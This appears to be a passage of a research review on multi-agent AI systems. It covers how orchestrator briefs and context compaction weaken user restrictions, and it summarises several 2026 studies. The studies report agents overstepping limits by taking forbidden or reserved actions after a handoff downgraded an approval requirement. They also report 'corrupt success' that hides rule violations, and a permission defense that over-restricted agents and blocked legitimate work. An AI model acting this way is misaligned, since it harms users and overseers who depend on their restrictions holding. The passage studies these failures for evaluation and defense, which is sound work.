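By early December 2026, no published study seems to have given the same parallel workers a full trace in one condition and a brief in another. In the closest earlier test, Ruan and colleagues called subagents one after another and used only 50 questions. In another experiment in the same paper, they kept Gemini 3 Flash as the subagent and changed the orchestrator. The system scored 80.0% on GAIA when Gemini 3 Flash was also the orchestrator, and 57.0% with the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Training Qwen3-8B on about 2,000 examples of orchestration raised the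 score to 68.5%. Better briefs may have contributed to this gain, but the trained orchestrator also made 56% more attempts.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, varied the message to two workers. It was free text, a structured form, or a list that quoted each requirement word for word and added a rule that software could check. In their synthetic tasks, only the orchestrator reads the user's request. Each worker proposes values for half of the settings, and another agent, the merger, makes the final decision. The main requirements involve settings from both halves, so neither worker can satisfy them alone.

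Their experiment is mainly about deliberate tampering, but some runs had none. With gpt-oss-20b, the decision broke a requirement in 11.1% of those runs when the workers had the quoted list and 2.8% when they had the structured form. With gemma-4-12b, the figures were 16.7% and 8.3%. Chen and colleagues didn't test these differences for significance, and the percentages could reflect as few as four failures against one and six against three. So there is no sign that exact quotation helped, even with software checking the decision against the list. Quotation also protects only the requirements that the orchestrator notices. No worker saw the user's whole request, so the experiment can't show whether providing it would have worked better.

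*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence on how briefs go wrong. It tested four models on looking up lists of simple facts, such as the release years of five books. An agent either searched for the facts itself or had to send each item to a fresh subagent running the same model. Both methods averaged 77% correct on facts from before the models' training cutoffs. On newer facts, the single agent scored 75% and the system with subagents 66%.

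Some of the loss came from details that the orchestrator added. One list included *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 didn't recognize the book, so it told the subagent to find the release year of the Lord Huron song with that title. The subagent returned 2015, the correct year for the song. When GPT-5 had to delegate and specified what kind of work a title was, it was right 93% of the time for older books and 6% of the time for new ones.

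This differs from the billing restriction because the orchestrator added something false instead of leaving something out. Attaching the user's request might help here. For another new novel, *The Calamity Club*, GPT-5 asked about a film in its brief. The subagent found the right book three times in its search results but still guessed 1913. If it had also read the user's list, it might have noticed that the user hadn't asked for a film. This idea has some support from MasDrift, a study cited by Chen and colleagues, in which returning to the original request at every call reduced unauthorized actions.

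Stojanovska and colleagues also changed what the subagents reported back. Web pages often failed to load, and the orchestrator could know this only if the subagent said so. When the researchers told subagents to report such failures, accuracy on economic growth figures rose from 35% to 44% for GPT-5 under compulsory delegation, but fell from 73% to 64% for GPT-OSS. Each result comes from 30 prompts, with a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so neither change is certain. If both are real, the effect of reporting failures depends on which model is the orchestrator.

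In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) studied the parallel subagents in OpenAI's Codex. On randomly chosen tasks that required building whole programs, subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. The researchers didn't vary the briefs, but they did compare a single agent that kept its conversation for many hours with a series of new sessions that inherited its code and started with an empty conversation. The new sessions made faster early progress on all three tasks but finished clearly ahead in only one comparison.

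Here too, a trace did some harm, though this time the model was reading its own. Lyu and colleagues found that the long-running agent kept making small edits to the same code with little improvement. A new session doesn't have that history to follow. They chose three hard tasks on which a single agent did badly, so a new session may help less on other tasks.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to build other AI tools, shows how researchers could trace a failure to a particular brief. In one case, the orchestrator's instructions specified that uploaded files would arrive with their contents in a field called "file_data", but its brief to the coding subagent left out that name. The subagent wrote code that looked for the contents under three other names, so the finished tool couldn't read the contract it was supposed to review. The benchmark classifies such a failure as a handoff loss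 if the orchestrator had the information but didn't include it in any brief. It has separate categories for information that the orchestrator never obtained and for instructions that the subagent had but didn't follow. Cursor or Anthropic could publish a similar audit of briefs.

Some designers already recommend fuller briefs. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), a system for long research tasks, subagents given only a bare instruction tended to search aimlessly or recheck facts that the main agent had already confirmed. The main agent therefore has to explain why the subtask matters, what it has established, what is still uncertain and what it has tried. KC and Budathoki's structured notes contain much the same items. Those notes saved effort for all three receivers but clearly improved success for only one.

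Developers could test this advice in Claude Code, which already offers both fresh subagents and forks, as the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains, but they would have to assign the two at random. If the main agent chose, it might fork only for the tasks that most needed the history. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) has this weakness as a test of handoffs. Its parent agent decides whether to resume an earlier subagent with its exact context or start a new one with written advice, so the subagents it resumes may be the ones that were already doing well.

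## Can a summary weaken an instruction without lowering the success rate?

The takeover studies mostly scored finished work. If a summary weakened an instruction but the receiver happened to do the right thing, the task counted as a success. Several other experiments from 2026 scored the message and the action separately and found many such cases.

### Mentioned or binding

In the example from Sun and colleagues, an agent must send a redacted vendor summary before a deadline. Company policy requires a security review first, and nobody has approved the summary. A reviewing agent correctly marks the missing approval as a reason to stop and gives requesting approval as the safe alternative. The next agent writes a handoff describing the approval as a formality that can come later. The executor, the agent that acts on the handoff, acknowledges that approval is missing and asks to send the summary.

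*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls the wider problem constraint drift, the loss of a constraint's "operational force". In one of its examples, an agent's instruction not to delete anything outside one folder becomes an instruction to clean up irrelevant files. This is a position paper with a small supporting study, so it is more useful for the concept than as evidence of how often this happens.

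### Scoring the message and the action separately

Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 episodes with six model configurations (five models, one of them in two modes). The tasks covered matters such as exporting customer data and changing audit logs. Each episode had three stages:

1. A reviewer with the full policy record identified the restriction. It did so correctly in every episode.
2. A model wrote a handoff in one of several prescribed ways.
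3. An executor chose an action from a list. It had the handoff and the goal, but not the full policy.

The policy never changed, so any weakening of the restriction happened in the handoff.

The first measure is deactivation. The researchers counted a restriction as preserved if the handoff still presented it as a reason to stop, named the missing condition and gave a safe alternative. They counted it as deactivated if the handoff dropped these elements or reduced the restriction to a caveat. The second measure is whether the executor chose an action that the original policy forbade. Deactivation depends only on the handoff, but the executor's choice also depends on the executor's instructions. Changing those instructions can therefore improve the second measure without improving the handoff.

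| Handoff | Episodes | Deactivation | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full restriction (two control groups) | 120 and 72 | 0% | 0% |
| Responsibility for approval deferred | 120 | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Past exception offered as precedent | 120 | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Multi-step compression | 72 | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Restriction absorbed into a plan | 72 | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Compression with fixed fields | 72 | 27.8% | 0% |
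| Light summary (separate test) | 48 | 25.0% | 0% |
| Normal handoff (separate test) | 48 | 100% | 54.2% |

Multi-step compression damaged more messages than deferring responsibility did, but led to about half as many forbidden actions. This may be because compression mostly removed information, such as who could give approval, whereas a deferred approval could look like permission to proceed. In one example of deferral, an old note came to look like authorization. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

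They tested which part of a restriction makes it binding by adding one part at a time to newly written handoffs. With nothing added, executors took a forbidden action in 81.2% of 64 episodes. Stating the missing prerequisite reduced this only to 73.4%, but adding a label with an instruction to stop reduced it to zero. Mentioning the missing prerequisite therefore did little unless the handoff also made clear that the executor had to stop.

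In another test, they kept 64 handoffs fixed, 95.3% of them damaged, and ran each through two executor setups. Executors took forbidden actions in 85.2% of the 128 runs. Restoring the full restriction reduced this to zero. Leaving the handoffs unchanged but prompting the executor to check for authorization reduced it to 1.6%.

### The cell that final results miss

The results for multi-step compression show how much an evaluation of final results can miss. The paper gives totals for each measure but not how they overlap, so each cell below is a range calculated from those totals.

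| | Permitted action | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| **Message intact** | 0–2 episodes | 0–2 episodes |
| **Message damaged** | 47–49 episodes | 21–23 episodes |

Someone who checked only the actions would find 49 successes and 23 failures. At least 47 of the 49 successes followed a damaged message, but their final results would look the same as those that followed an intact one. An evaluator who followed Anthropic's advice to judge what an agent produced instead of its steps would therefore miss the cases in the bottom-left cell. The top-right cell contains a different failure, in which the message is intact but the receiver breaks the rule, as when two receivers in HSC-Bench repeated an address update.

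In the authorization test, the share of runs without a forbidden action rose from about 15% to 98% even though the handoffs were identical. A company tracking only forbidden actions might conclude that it had fixed its summaries, but the improvement would last only as long as every later reader of those summaries received the same prompt.

Weakened restrictions can also go unnoticed when a careful executor avoids the forbidden actions anyway. GPT-5.4 mini took no forbidden actions in any of its 216 episodes, although 22.7% of its restrictions were deactivated. DeepSeek V4 Pro, by contrast, had a forbidden-action rate of 43% in one mode and 58% in the other.

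Final results can also hide violations along the way. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for reaching the correct end state while breaking mandatory constraints. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports such violations in runs with perfect scores on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. But a count of hidden violations is informative only if the rules matter, and 449 of the 723 violations counted in Claude's runs consisted of writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which probably harmed nobody.

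### Why the rates don't describe deployed systems

Sun and colleagues used synthetic tasks and designed several of the handoffs to weaken the restriction. A model that has to defer responsibility for an approval will naturally make the approval look less urgent. In multi-step compression, a single model call simulated the whole chain instead of a series of agents passing the message along.

The executor's instructions also affected the result. The researchers told it to treat the handoff as authoritative, to stop for an explicit blocker and to continue past a caveat. Once a handoff had turned the blocker into a caveat, the executor was following its instructions if it sent the document. These instructions also help explain why adding a stop label worked so well. A deployed agent might be more suspicious of a missing approval or ignore a stop label.

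Every task contained an unresolved restriction, so an executor that refused all risky actions would have scored perfectly. The authorization prompt may have worked partly by making executors refuse more often. Testing this would require similar tasks in which someone had already given approval.

The evidence is weakest for the mildest damage. For compression with fixed fields, the main scoring method detected deactivation in 27.8% of episodes, but a separate model auditor detected a loss in only 2.8%. The light summaries might also contain less damage than their 25% deactivation rate suggests, though the paper gives no auditor's figure for them. They led to no forbidden actions in 48 episodes, but a true rate of up to about 6% would also be consistent with that result. The result for multi-step compression is better supported, because the auditor detected a loss in 86.1% of those episodes.

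### Do other experiments agree?

*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Microsoft and two universities, followed a discount request through a simulated sales team. In one episode, a finance manager personally favored an 18% discount that the pricing committee hadn't approved. A summary left out the lack of committee approval, the customer database listed the request as reviewed, and the final email to the customer described the discount as approved.

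Across 150 episodes with ten models, the error usually developed in stages. The first summary misstated how tentative the information was in 137 of 146 cases, but misstated the decision in only three. By the time an agent filled in the customer database, the decision was wrong in 43 of 150 cases. Checking the first summary for the word "approved" would have revealed few problems, even though the summary had already lost the information later agents needed.

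Of the 96 errors that appeared during handoffs, agents caught 60 before they reached the customer. But in 38 of the 150 episodes (25.3%), the final email misstated whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested compaction with seven models and nine rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. When the rule was fully visible, no model broke it. After one compaction, models broke it in 30% of episodes. Three model judges rechecked 81 of the compacted histories. The rule had survived in 18, none of which led to a violation. It was missing from the other 63, but about 38 of those didn't lead to a violation either.

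The damaged messages that did no visible harm can be counted in a similar way in four experiments:

| Experiment | Messages with a lost or weakened restriction, or a misstated status | No violation or final error |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, multi-step compression | 70 | 47–49 (67–70%) |
| Wang and colleagues, inbox | 75 | 47 (63%) |
| Chen, compaction | 63 | about 38 (60%) |
| Ma and colleagues, discount | 96 | 60 (63%) |

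The percentages are close, probably by coincidence, since the tasks and the definitions of damage differ. They are all high partly because agents often avoid a forbidden action without needing the rule. When Chen gave the models no rule, they took the forbidden action in only 47% of episodes. They needed the rule most for company-specific policies, a category that includes the billing restriction. Compaction raised violations of those policies by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for safety rules that models often follow anyway, such as not revealing a customer's Social Security number.

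### A safe result can depend on the receiver

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of delegation itself. Agents received 600 office tasks in which the user reserved some actions for later approval. For example, an agent might have to check and prepare a batch of payments without issuing any. The agents had the tools for both the permitted and the reserved actions. None of the tasks contained an attack or a handoff designed to weaken the user's restriction, which avoids one of the main objections to the experiment on missing approvals.

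When GPT-5.6 Sol filled every role in the multi-agent designs, the restriction was weak or missing for the executing agent in 44.7% of runs, but agents took an unauthorized action in only 0.6%, so almost none of the losses showed up in the agents' actions. Xu and colleagues then kept Sol as the lead agent and used the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano for the executing agents. In the designs with an orchestrator, the restriction was lost about as often as before, but the rate of unauthorized actions rose from 1.0% to 24.9%.

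A company could realistically make this change, because cheaper subagents save money. Cognition's Fusion similarly pairs a strong main agent with a cheaper sidekick. A company that had tested only the all-Sol system would have had almost no warning of the problem, although inspecting its briefs would have revealed it.

Chen also varied the summarizing model and the acting model separately, and concluded that violations depend on the former, not the latter. Both appear to matter in the published figures. When DeepSeek wrote the summaries, the violation rate ranged from 33% with Claude acting to 93% with DeepSeek acting. When GLM wrote them, the rate stayed between 7% and 13% for all three acting models.

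The studies disagree about whether agents obey a restriction that survives. Agents always obeyed a surviving rule in Chen's rechecked episodes, but often broke one in *MasDrift*. With Qwen3.7 Plus in a three-level hierarchy, agents took a reserved action in 33.5% of runs, while the judge found a weakened or missing restriction in only 1.3%. So in at least 32% of runs, an agent broke a restriction that the judge considered intact. A comparison with human raters showed that the judge missed some losses, but far too few to explain this gap.

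A worker may treat an order from its orchestrator as the user's approval, though Xu and colleagues didn't test that explanation. A single Qwen agent with the same tasks and tools took a reserved action in only 0.2% of runs. Delegation can apparently make agents overstep even when the message passes a retention check, so a company would need to inspect both the briefs and the agents' actions.

It would also need to check that agents still do their work. In one defense that Xu and colleagues tested, each agent passed a list of permissions to the next and could narrow it but not widen it. This eliminated unauthorized actions, but the agents narrowed the permissions too far, which blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the tasks required and lowered completion by as much as 36.3 points. Checking each call against the user's original request allowed some unauthorized actions but changed completion by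 at most 4.5 points.

### Where restrictions disappear

More than 70% of the lost restrictions in *MasDrift* disappeared at the first handoff, when the lead agent restated the user's request. Adding levels to the hierarchy mostly gave agents more chances to act without those restrictions.

Restating a message doesn't always damage it. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, passed briefs of twelve facts, including prohibitions, through six agents and told each to reproduce the complete brief. With a strong model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived in every format. All the facts survived when a plain-language instruction told the agents to include every fact and to copy names, numbers and codes exactly. With a model of only 1.5 billion parameters, between 61% and 82% of the facts survived.

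This is good evidence that capable models can carry a restriction through several handoffs when their task is to copy it. An orchestrator's job is harder because it has to decide which facts each worker needs. Zeng also measured whether a grader could find each fact in the message. A grader could still find that an approval was missing, even if the handoff described the approval as a formality.

Cutting text from a history can be just as bad as rewriting it, although *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review, suggests that rewriting, rather than shortening, causes the loss. Chen found more violations when the software kept only recent messages (38%) than when a model summarized the history (26%). In tests by Wang and colleagues, keeping only the last five turns preserved almost none of the rules they had placed at the start of long histories. The loss depends on whether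 the method keeps the messages in which the user stated the rules. Replacing old tool outputs with placeholders keeps those messages, but deleting the oldest messages removes them.

An instruction can also be lost when an agent merges reports from several others. *AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployment engineer agent that receives a verified software image from one agent and a different image from another. It produces a complete, valid configuration that passes every outcome check but doesn't use the verified image. Across four models, such constraints disappeared more often when an agent combined several agents' work than in a simple chain. The models were small or fairly old, so the size of the effect may be different for current orchestrators.

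Stored memories can similarly lose information that limits how agents should use them. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *When Memory Becomes Authority* that agents sometimes saved an outsider's claim about a user as though the user had stated it. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory method, but in only 17.8% of cases on average. Agents given such memories without the source took an unauthorized action 50.3% of the time.

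Keeping restrictions outside the summary worked well in two of the compaction studies. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and add any rules it found to a separate list. The usual compaction methods kept 17% of the rules on average, while the list kept over 90%. In a test with two possible answers, compliance rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%. Chen restored each rule word for word after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens, and found no violations. Neither experiment involved a subagent, but software could attach the same list to every brief.
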